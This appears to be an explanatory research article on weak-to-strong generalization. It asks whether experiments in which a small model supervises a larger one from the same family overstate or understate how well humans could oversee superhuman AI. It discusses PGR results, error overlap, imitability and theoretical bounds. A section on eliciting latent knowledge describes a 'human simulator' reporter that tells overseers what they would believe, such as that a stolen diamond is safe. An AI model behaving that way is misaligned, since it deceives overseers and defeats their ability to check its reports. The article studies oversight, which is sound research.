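# Do weak-to-strong experiments within one model family overstate or understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI?

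## The weak-to-strong experiment and what a shared model family means

Weak-to-strong generalization is a topic in AI safety research that concerns what happens when a capable AI model learns a task from imperfect labels supplied by a less capable source. The capable model often ends up better at the task than the source, and researchers measure how much better. The topic matters because people may become the less capable source once they have to train and check AI systems that surpass them. In most experiments, a small language model stands in for the people, and it usually comes from the same developer and series as the large model it supervises. Humans don't share this family tie, so the measured gains could overstate or understate how well human oversight would work.

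### Why people may become weak supervisors

Developers steer AI assistants largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark which they prefer, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict those preferences. The developers then train the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The method works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

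In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued that this condition will fail for superhuman models. In their example, an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and could not check the assistant's answers about it either. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats the problem as more immediate, since models already write vast amounts of code and people may lose the ability to understand it.

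People overseeing a superhuman model would still rate answers and flag dangers, but they would make more mistakes. The model might learn to predict their ratings, mistakes included, because that is what the training rewards. Or the ratings might work by elicitation, getting the model to use knowledge it already has. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor does not have to teach the model anything new, and flawed ratings may be enough to indicate which task the supervisor has in mind.

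### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to supervise in 2023, so they moved the whole problem down to levels of ability where they could check the answers. The experiment relies on fine-tuning, which is further training of an already pretrained model on a narrower task. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for some task. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
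2. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's labels, with no correct labels in sight. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when training brings out all it has.

The researchers then score all three models on test questions with known answers. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets, covering topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. They split each training set in two, trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other. The labels were probabilities, so the student's training data included the supervisor's confidence in each answer.

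The standard summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly and the strong ceiling is 85%, a gap of 15 points. A student that scores 77.5% has recovered 7.5 of those points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its errors, would score 70% and have a PGR of 0, and one that reached 85% would have a PGR of 1.

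PGR is a ratio, so it can change even when the student's score does not. If the ceiling in the example were 80% instead of 85%, the same score would give a PGR of 0.75. A comparison between two students can therefore shift because the ceiling shifted, even if both learned just as well from bad labels as before. When the supervisor and ceiling have nearly the same score, the ratio means very little. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, had to set aside four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them.

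A more basic limit is that PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student. Burns and colleagues used these labels for scientific purposes, and noted that nobody will have them for tasks that a superhuman model can solve and people cannot evaluate. Developers can therefore measure PGR in experiments that simulate human oversight, but not when people oversee a superhuman model on such tasks.

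### What the original experiments found

The 2023 experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, without the later training that turns such models into assistants. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting and across nearly all combinations of model sizes, by margins that depended heavily on the task.

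Results were best on the language tasks, where plain training on the supervisor's labels gave a PGR above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, which is encouraging for extrapolating to students far more capable than their supervisors.

The pairing of the smallest supervisor with the largest student most closely matches people overseeing something much smarter than themselves. For that pairing, the median PGR was about 0.25 with plain training and nearly 0.8 with an added "confidence loss". Plain training pushes the student's answer towards the supervisor's label. The confidence loss pushes it towards a blend of that label and the student's own current answer, which is first rounded to yes or no. The student's own answer starts with no weight and can reach three quarters of the total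 after the first fifth of training, so a student that strongly disagrees with a label can go on disagreeing. Collin Burns said in the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, shortly before publication, that a supervisor with around 60% accuracy could yield a student with over 80%.

The confidence loss is less broadly useful than that jump suggests. It did slightly worse than plain training for the smaller students. EleutherAI tested it with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. It helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. However, EleutherAI roughly estimated that its models were in a size range where the original experiments had also shown little effect.

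On chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by training in stages, with each model labeling data for a slightly larger one. This method helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

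Weak-to-strong training worked worst on reward modeling, where the models had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. PGR was roughly 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the student was only moderately larger than its supervisor. This is arguably the most important result for oversight, since developers using RLHF build a reward model from human judgments. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

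Later methods have surpassed these figures. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen line and a dataset of chat preferences, a task similar to the one that had produced poor results in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspected that they had not elicited a strong enough signal from the larger model, and also observed that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular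 models and data used to develop them.

PGR has ranged from close to zero to nearly 0.8 within a single model family, and has gone from 0.23 to 0.97 for a single pair of models. Task and training method evidently affect PGR a great deal, so any effect of a shared family has to be distinguished from theirs.

### What "same family" can mean

"Shared model family" can refer to several kinds of shared origin, and an experiment may have only some of them. Burns and colleagues wrote that their models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model in the GPT-4 series with about GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself, which is an older and separate model.

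The most obvious thing two models can share is training data. If the text contains a popular misconception or barely covers some subject, both models learned from the same flawed source. Two models can also share an architecture, which is the design of the network, such as the number of layers and how they pass information along. They can share a training recipe, which is everything the developer chooses about training, such as the optimization method and the order of the data. They can even share starting weights, the network's numerical values before training, which are normally drawn at random. "Lineage" is a useful term for all of these links, and for the case where one model has trained on the other's outputs.

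*Pythia* (2023) presents an unusually uniform family of language models, with the same architecture and data order across sizes. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used four of them, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, because they had the same data and training procedure and differed only in parameter count. Two Pythia models in a weak-to-strong experiment would have about as much in common as separately trained models of different sizes can.

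Even these two models would not share starting weights, because the small model in a family is not normally an earlier version of the large one. A large network has bigger weight matrices than a small one, or more of them, so there is no natural way to match their weights one to one. Each size normally starts from its own random weights. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) notes that developers often train every size in a family from scratch.

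The same paper describes the exception, in which a developer trains only the largest model, cuts parts out of it ("pruning"), and then trains what remains to match the original's outputs ("distillation"). The smaller model then inherits some of the larger one's weights. Meta did this with Llama 3.2. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matched the layers of the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models to the specific layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which they derive. According to the model card that NVIDIA hosts, the small models also trained on the output scores of Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger 70B model. If Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B in an experiment, the two would therefore be far more closely related than two sizes trained from scratch, although both pairs might be called "same family".

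Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even when both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition suits their purpose of finding out whether somebody has built on another developer's weights, but it would be a poor guide here, because two models that are independent in this sense could still have picked up the same misconceptions from the same text.

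A shared brand name can also make two models seem more closely related than they are. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base. The two models belong to different generations, and only the smaller one had already been trained as a chatbot. These differences make it hard to justify treating their relationship as the same as the one within the GPT-4 series.

One solution is to vary separately the factors that models in a family may share. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) does this for a related problem, the passing of traits from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. Its experiments change the starting weights, data order, training text, size and architecture, rather than only comparing "same model" with "different model". The label "same family" in a weak-to-strong result is much less specific.

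### The question, stated exactly

Same-family experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI if they produce larger gains than human supervisors would get, and understate it if they produce smaller ones. The experiments measure only the gains from supervision by a weaker model, not the gains from human supervision of superhuman AI.

In the earlier example, a small model with 70% accuracy supervises a student whose ceiling is 85%, and the student reaches 77.5%, so PGR is 0.5. Suppose people label the same examples, also with 70% accuracy, and an identical student trains on their labels. If that student reaches 80%, PGR is about 0.67 and the model supervisor understated what people could achieve. If it reaches only 74.5%, PGR is 0.3 and the model supervisor overstated it. The original PGR is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. For the same reason, neither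 the 0.1 on reward modeling nor the 0.97 from the AI agents can establish whether model supervisors overstate or understate what people could achieve.

EleutherAI used a Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B, which comes from a different developer, and PGR was positive on all 21 informative datasets. Gains therefore do not require a shared family, but this result does not show whether a shared family raises or lowers them. Testing that would require comparing the Qwen supervisor with an equally accurate supervisor from the student's own family, teaching the same student.

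Even that comparison would not fully capture human oversight, because a human is not simply a model from another family. People wrote much of the text on which language models train, so human errors may be especially easy for a superhuman model to copy. Burns and colleagues call this worry "imitation saliency", and OpenAI's announcement of their paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), lists it as a reason why generalization could be harder in future. Their other main worry, "pretraining leakage", is that the students had already seen human-level answers during pretraining. This concerns the choice of task and could inflate the gains regardless of who supplies the labels.

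Burns and colleagues suggested a direct check, having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results look similar, but left it for future work. Such a test would at least compare a human supervisor with a model supervisor, though on tasks that some adult can still grade.

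## The two opposing arguments and the assumptions they need

A small model and a person can label the same questions with the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. Two arguments start from this fact and reach opposite conclusions about same-family experiments. One is about which questions the supervisor gets wrong, and the other is about how easily the student can learn to reproduce the wrong answers. Both compare a human with an equally accurate model, because a difference in accuracy could change the student's gains regardless of family.

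### The case that experiments understate human oversight

1. Models from one family tend to get the same questions wrong.
2. A student cannot correct a mistake that it shares with its supervisor.
3. Human mistakes overlap less with the student's mistakes.
4. Human supervisors would therefore produce larger gains than equally accurate supervisors from the student's own family.

I have to go elsewhere than a single source for these steps, because different researchers support different ones.

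Premise 1 has the least direct support. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, make the broader claim that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models but paired only models from different developers, to avoid distortion from one model having been trained on another. This precaution suggests that they expected related models to make similar mistakes, but it does not measure how similar.

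Goel and colleagues also supply the reasoning behind premise 2. They proposed that students gain from "complementary knowledge", which here means what the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong even after training on correct labels. Consistent with this, they found larger gains where supervisor and student erred on different questions. When both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, the label confirms the student's mistake. The phrase "cannot correct" in premise 2 is slightly too strong, because good labels on related questions might change the student's answer, but the argument works if such corrections are rare.

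The best evidence for premise 3 comes from research on combining human and AI judgments. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A correlation of zero would mean no more overlap than chance. The errors of two models from the same family might overlap even more, but the study did not test such a pair.

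Human mistakes are still far from independent of a model's. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, compared with the roughly 22% expected if their errors were independent. Xu and colleagues, using a different model and set of tasks, found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items.

None of these three papers draws the conclusion in step 4, which is an inference about human supervisors from their combined results. Goel and colleagues trained students on labels from models, and the other two teams combined human and AI answers without training a student on human labels.

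### The case that experiments overstate human oversight

1. Because supervisor and student share origins, the supervisor's labels follow distinctions that the student already represents.
2. Large models find it hard to copy small models' mistakes.
3. Superhuman models will find it easy to copy human mistakes.
4. Human supervisors would therefore produce smaller gains than equally accurate supervisors from the student's own family.

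Burns and colleagues accept part of premise 1, since their case for elicitation assumes that the student already represents the task. EleutherAI describes the same idea in terms of evidence and prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed shortcuts than for the truth, because the shortcuts also predict the supervisor's mistakes. But the student has a strong prior in favour of the truth, and it surpasses its supervisor when that prior outweighs the evidence from the labels.

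Neither source attributes this to a shared family, and EleutherAI saw gains with a Qwen supervisor and a Llama student. The claim that it happens "because supervisor and student share origins" is therefore an added assumption. Shared origins could even count against the conclusion. If they help a student represent the distinctions behind its supervisor's correct labels, they may also help it represent the distinctions behind the wrong ones, in which case it would copy more mistakes.

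Premise 2 is based on a surprising pattern in the 2023 experiments. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn the errors and the training rewarded learning them. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Students still copied some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

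At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A larger student makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it would agree with fewer of the supervisor's errors even if it had never seen the supervisor's labels. Isolating copying would require comparing the student with an identical model trained on correct labels and counting how many more of the supervisor's errors the student reproduces.

Premise 3 is imitation saliency. A superhuman model trained on human text may already have a detailed representation of human judgment, including its mistakes, before it is trained on any labels. Today's students had no comparable pretraining in imitating small models. In EleutherAI's terms, the human answer would also have a strong prior, which could cancel the advantage that the true answer has in current experiments.

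Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain training, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks, and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.8. Easy copying can therefore eliminate the gains, but a superhuman model would have to infer a person's mistakes rather than find them in the prompt, so the test doesn't show how easy human mistakes will be to copy.

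Unlike the first argument, this one has a source for the step from model supervisors to human ones. Burns and colleagues wrote that imitation saliency may inflate performance in today's experiments. But their reasoning does not depend on the two models sharing a family. If small models' mistakes are hard to copy and human mistakes are easy to copy, then experiments with a small supervisor from another developer would also give overly hopeful results.

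### The human simulator

The worry about copying is older than weak-to-strong experiments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* through the example of an AI that runs a security system protecting a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted videos look good. But the video can also look good when the actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

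To predict such a video correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere inside it. The developers therefore train an additional component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They use human answers as labels, taken from situations simple enough for people to judge. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The **direct translator** takes what the AI has worked out about the situation and puts it in human terms.
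- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer correctly in the simple situations. If a thief uses a trick that people could not detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Labeling mistakes make training more likely to produce the human simulator. When a person mislabels a training example, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores well, while the direct translator gives the true answer and loses points. Even perfect labels would not solve the problem, because both reporters would then score the same.

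Adding another incentive to the training may not solve it either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, which might favor those that draw on the AI's inner knowledge. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the AI's internal state as a source of randomness and then describing a situation that fits the video. This counterexample applies when simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly.

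Christiano and colleagues wanted training methods that work in the worst case, so they rejected a method once they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. Their report therefore shows that a human simulator is possible, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Weak-to-strong experiments give some evidence about how likely it is, since most students did not perfectly simulate their supervisors. But those supervisors were small models, so the result applies to human supervisors only if humans are about as hard to simulate.

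### Error overlap and imitability

The two arguments concern different quantities, error overlap and imitability. Error overlap is how much more often the supervisor and student are wrong on the same questions than chance would predict, given their accuracies. Imitability is how well the student can learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes from the training labels. Overlap can be low while imitability is high, for example if the supervisor's mistakes fall on questions the student would otherwise get right but follow a simple rule that the student learns quickly.

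Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical reason for treating imitability separately. In the linear models they study, a student absorbs the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent the larger part of the supervisor's error and 3 when it can represent only the smaller part. Full fine-tuning of a language model is not linear, so the result illustrates the distinction but doesn't predict any particular PGR.

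An invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions shows how the two quantities interact. The supervisor gets 300 wrong, and the student would get 150 wrong if it were fully elicited (trained on correct labels). Suppose the student is instead trained on the supervisor's labels, and is then right wherever the supervisor and the fully elicited student are both right and wrong wherever both are wrong. Its accuracy then depends on how it answers the questions where those two disagree. Exactly one of them is right on each of these, because the answers are yes or no.

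| | High overlap | Low overlap (chance level) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 120 | 45 |
| Both right | 670 | 595 |
| In conflict | 210 | 360 |
| PGR if training resolves 70% of conflicts correctly | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| PGR if training resolves 50% of conflicts correctly | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With high overlap and a 70% success rate, the student gets 670 + 147 = 817 questions right. That is 117 more than the supervisor, out of a possible gain of 150, so PGR is 0.78. With low overlap and the same success rate, it gets 595 + 252 = 847 right, and PGR is 0.98. These figures illustrate the understating argument, in which the small model is the high-overlap supervisor and the human is the low-overlap one. At a 50% success rate, low overlap has no advantage.

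Now suppose the low-overlap supervisor's mistakes are also easier to copy, so that training resolves only 55% of its conflicts correctly. The student gets 793 questions right and PGR falls to 0.62, below the 0.78 of the high-overlap supervisor. The order has reversed, as the overstating argument predicts, even though the human's mistakes overlap less. The two supervisors would give the same PGR if training resolved about 62% of the low-overlap supervisor's conflicts correctly.

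To interpret that break-even rate, suppose the student keeps its own answer in 78% of conflicts and adopts the supervisor's in the other 22%, regardless of which is right. It then resolves 70% of conflicts correctly with high overlap and only 62% with low overlap, but PGR is 0.78 in both cases. Reducing the shared errors from 120 to 45 adds 75 conflicts in which only the student is right and 75 in which only the supervisor is right, so a student that cannot tell the two kinds apart gains nothing from the extra disagreement.

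Premises 1 to 3 of the understating argument are therefore not enough. The student must also be selective, adopting the supervisor's answer more readily when that answer is right than when it is wrong. Goel and colleagues found some sign of this, as their students were right on 71.9% of the questions that only the supervisor had got wrong and on 42.2% of those that only the fully elicited student had got wrong. A student that kept its own answer 71.9% of the time, whether or not the supervisor was right, would have been right on 28.1% of the second group.

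In the example, these rates give a PGR of 0.75 with high overlap and 0.82 with low overlap, a much smaller advantage for low overlap than in the table. Even this advantage may be overstated, because two training runs of the same student can produce different answers to hard questions. Some of the 42.2% could therefore be luck rather than knowledge gained from the supervisor.

### What each side must show about people

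The argument that these experiments understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI needs two assumptions. Human mistakes must overlap less with the student's than an equally accurate family member's mistakes do, and any extra copying must be too small to cancel the benefit. The difference in overlap is probably smaller than in the example, where the low-overlap supervisor errs independently of the student. Shi and colleagues measured correlations of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between a human and a model, which would correspond to about 143 and 112 shared errors in the example. If training resolved 70% of conflicts correctly in both cases, PGR would be 0.72 and 0.80. This conversion is rough because the people and models in that study were about equally accurate, while the supervisor and student in the example are not.

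People overseeing a superhuman model will probably have help from other models, which could shrink the difference further. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The study did not establish that the assistance caused this drop. If the assistance did cause it, and the assistant came from the student's own family, human labels could acquire some of the overlap that the argument attributes to model supervisors.

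Overlap also matters less as the student improves, because the student cannot share more mistakes than it makes. If the fully elicited student in the example got only 10 questions wrong, reducing overlap from complete to chance level would cut shared errors from 10 to 3. That could change PGR by at most about 0.02, whereas copying could still reduce it to zero. Imitability therefore matters more than overlap for a student far beyond its supervisors. Overlap would still matter on questions that even a fully elicited superhuman model often gets wrong.

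The argument that these experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI requires human mistakes to be easier to learn from labels than a small model's mistakes. General skill at predicting human text does not guarantee this. A model may easily predict that people will fall for a common misconception or a persuasive but false answer, yet be unable to predict which question a tired rater will misread. The argument is strongest if the mistakes people make when supervising superhuman AI are mostly predictable.

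The student must also use its predictions of human mistakes when it answers. A model can predict what a person would say and still give a different answer, and the training method affects whether it does. In the 2023 experiments, the confidence loss made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, though it recovered little performance when the mistakes were trivial to copy. A fair comparison between human and model supervisors would therefore need the same training method for both.

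## What mathematical models say about shared mistakes

Much of the theory uses simplified models in place of language models. Each model has a fixed internal representation of its inputs, and fine-tuning changes only how it combines the features in that representation into a prediction. The predictions are usually numbers, and the error is the average squared difference from the correct values. These simplifications let researchers calculate exactly which of a supervisor's mistakes a student can reproduce.

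### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result on which much later work builds:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22.

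The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The student can represent the truth, meaning that some combination of its features gives the right answer to every input.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available. This holds when fine-tuning adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- Training finds the available function closest to the supervisor's labels, as it would with unlimited data.

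The proof represents each possible set of predictions as a point. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The sets of predictions the student can learn form a region that contains the correct set. The supervisor's set usually lies outside that region, and training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor's.

The supervisor, student and truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor, and the step would stay inside the region because the region is convex. This is impossible because the student is already the region's nearest point to the supervisor. When an angle is at least 90 degrees, the square of the side opposite it is at least the sum of the squares of the other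 two sides, so 0.30 is at least the student's error plus 0.08.

The gain comes entirely from supervisor errors that the student fails to reproduce. If the student could represent all of those errors, the misfit would be zero and the student would copy its supervisor. The theorem therefore concerns whether the student can imitate the supervisor's errors. It does not address how much their errors overlap, because a student that can represent the truth makes no mistakes when fully elicited.

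Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and are trained on a limited number of labels. This bound has extra terms, one of which grows with the square root of the student's best possible error. If that error were 0.01, its square root would be 0.1, which is more than the misfit in the example, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies the square root.

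In their experiments, small transformers supervised a larger one in predicting the properties of molecules, and the student's gains closely tracked misfit. But on one dataset, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all eight supervisors listed. The extra terms evidently matter on real data, although the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit was still the best.

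When the better model supervised the worse one instead, the student's disagreement with its supervisor (the misfit) measured how much accuracy the student lost. Disagreement is therefore a good sign only if the student is the one that can represent the truth.

### Inherited and filtered errors

If the student can combine its features in any linear way, the angle in the proof is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equation. Li and Cai's split between inherited and filtered errors generalizes this case to students that cannot fully represent the truth:

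student's error = ceiling's error + inherited part

Substituting this into the definition of PGR, with errors in place of scores, gives:

PGR = 1 − inherited part / (supervisor's error − ceiling's error)

Suppose two supervisors each have an error of 0.30 and teach a student whose ceiling has no error. PGR is 0.27 if the student inherits an error of 0.22 from the first supervisor, and 0.67 if it inherits an error of 0.10 from the second. In these models, same-family experiments understate what people could achieve if the student inherits less of a human's error than of an equally accurate small model's, and overstate it if the student inherits more.

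Complementary knowledge gives less support here than it might seem to for the argument that these experiments understate human oversight. The ceiling is the best prediction the student's features allow, so no supervisor can correct the errors that remain there. Li and Cai give an example in which the same labels produce the same student, with a misfit of 1, in two worlds with different true answers. In one, the supervisor is right about something the student cannot represent, and the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. In the other, the supervisor is wrong about it, and the student's error is 3 lower. Nobody could tell which world they were in without correct labels. Developers relying on human oversight would have the same problem, because they could measure misfit but could not check whether the disagreements were improvements.

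Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derived a bound that does not need the student to represent the truth:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

For an error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.08, this bound is 0.69, compared with 0.22 from the misfit theorem. It loosens as disagreement grows, because the student may have moved away from the truth.

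Osooli and colleagues split the misfit between student and supervisor into differences in average prediction (bias), the spread of each model's predictions (variance) and how far the predictions move together (covariance). High covariance reduces disagreement, but the researchers note that it may reflect shared errors. Using human preference data, they looked for cases where the student was confidently wrong while the supervisor was unsure. These failures were more strongly associated with the variance of the student's predictions than with the covariance. This is only weak evidence against the importance of shared mistakes, since two models that are right about the same things also have high covariance.

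Other researchers have relaxed the misfit theorem's assumptions while keeping its general form. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, the type of task used in most language-model experiments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirements that the student's set of functions be convex and include the true function.

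Their result holds on average over the randomness in training both models, and it includes a leftover term that can cancel the gain. The term vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Averaging removes errors caused by chance in one supervisor's training but keeps any mistake that all of them would make. By analogy, a student trained on human ratings might correct one rater's slips but keep a misconception that most raters share.

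### When similar features spread noise

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyzed similarity directly. They assume that both models can represent the truth almost perfectly. The supervisor makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so its errors are mostly accidents of its training data. Their main result uses these quantities:

- d_w and d_s are the "intrinsic dimensions" of the supervisor and student, roughly the number of independent features each uses for the task.
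- d_sw is the "correlation dimension", which measures how much the two sets of features overlap. It is zero if they are unrelated and equals the smaller of d_w and d_s if one set contains the other.
- n is the number of noisy labels on which the supervisor trained, and σ² is the variance of their noise.
- N is the number of examples that the supervisor labels for the student.

The supervisor's error from noise is σ²d_w/n. The student's is:

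σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × [d_sw + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_sw)]

The first term in the square brackets is noise in the features that both models use. The student copies it in full, and more labels from the supervisor don't reduce it. The second term is noise in features that only the supervisor uses. It acts as random error in the student's training and averages out as N grows. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the supervisor identifies a car's brand by its shape and the student by its logo. The supervisor's mistakes about shapes have little to do with logos, so the student can't learn them as a rule about logos.

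The simulations used a d_w of 200, a d_s of 100 and values of d_sw from 10 to 90. With 10,000 labels from the supervisor, the term in square brackets is 11.9 for the least similar pair and 91.1 for the most similar, compared with 200 for the supervisor. If n is also large and both models represent the truth almost perfectly, the PGR guaranteed by the theory falls from about 0.94 for the least similar pair to about 0.54 for the most similar.

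A test on real data was consistent with this. CLIP, an image model, learned to estimate people's ages from photographs labeled by five versions of ResNet, an older image model. PGR tended to be higher when the supervisor was less similar to CLIP. But none of the supervisors was from CLIP's family, and they differed in size as well as similarity, so the test did not isolate the effect of a shared family.

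This is the clearest theoretical support for the argument that same-family experiments understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI. The reason is that similar features make the supervisor's mistakes easier for the student to copy, whereas the original argument was that the fully elicited student would make the same mistakes. This also counts against the argument that these experiments overstate human oversight, which assumes that the mistakes of a smaller model from the same family are especially hard to copy.

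The conclusion still depends on whether the student's features overlap less with a human's than with those of a smaller model from the same family. If the worry about imitation saliency is right, d_sw would be close to d_w for a human supervisor, and the formula would give almost no gain.

### Misleading cues

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extended this analysis to tasks with misleading cues. Photographs usually show cows in pasture and camels in desert, so an image classifier may rely on the background and mistake a cow in the desert for a camel. In the paper's mathematical model, "core" features describe the animal and "group" features determine whether the background is typical.

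The supervisor and student each represent only some aspects of the background, which the matrices T and S describe respectively. Their similarity matrix is Ξ = TᵀS. The sum of its squared entries, ‖Ξ‖², is zero when the two models represent unrelated aspects. It is largest when the supervisor represents every aspect the student does, and then it equals the number of aspects the student represents.

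Suppose each model represents four aspects. With plentiful labels, and leaving aside the misleading cue itself, the student's error is (1 + ‖Ξ‖²)/5 times the supervisor's, where ‖Ξ‖² measures how similar the two models are. This ratio rises from one fifth when they have nothing in common to one when they match completely. Similarity also makes the student worse at correcting the supervisor's reliance on the cue, if atypical examples are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels.

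If those proportions differ, a student can fail to beat even a completely dissimilar supervisor. In one of the paper's examples, atypical cases make up 40% of the supervisor's training data but only 10% of the data it labels. The student's gain over the supervisor disappears when the typical and atypical groups are far enough apart. A regression is most reliable near the average of its training data, so its errors grow when it labels a different mix. In experiments on four image datasets, gains also tended to shrink as the proportions diverged.

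This suggests that current experiments could also overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI for a reason unrelated to model family. In the 2023 experiments, supervisors labeled examples much like those they had trained on, but people overseeing a superhuman model might have to judge work quite unlike anything they had learned to judge.

### When the supervisor lacks knowledge

Dong and colleagues treat the supervisor's errors mainly as noise, but a supervisor can also be wrong because it lacks some knowledge. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyzes how this limits the student. It compares the main features of the two models' representations to find what the student's features cover and the supervisor's do not. Errors in this area keep the student below its ceiling, because correct labels would have taught it something that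 the supervisor's labels leave out.

Greater similarity between the supervisor and the student can help. A student with no better labels can copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it copies fewer when the supervisor covers more of the student's main features. Xue and colleagues turned this into a measure that doesn't need correct labels, and it correlated strongly with the student's performance in experiments that included 52 language models and five language tasks. However, a supervisor that covers more of what the student knows will often be more accurate too, so the correlation doesn't establish that a more similar supervisor would be better than a less similar one with the same accuracy.

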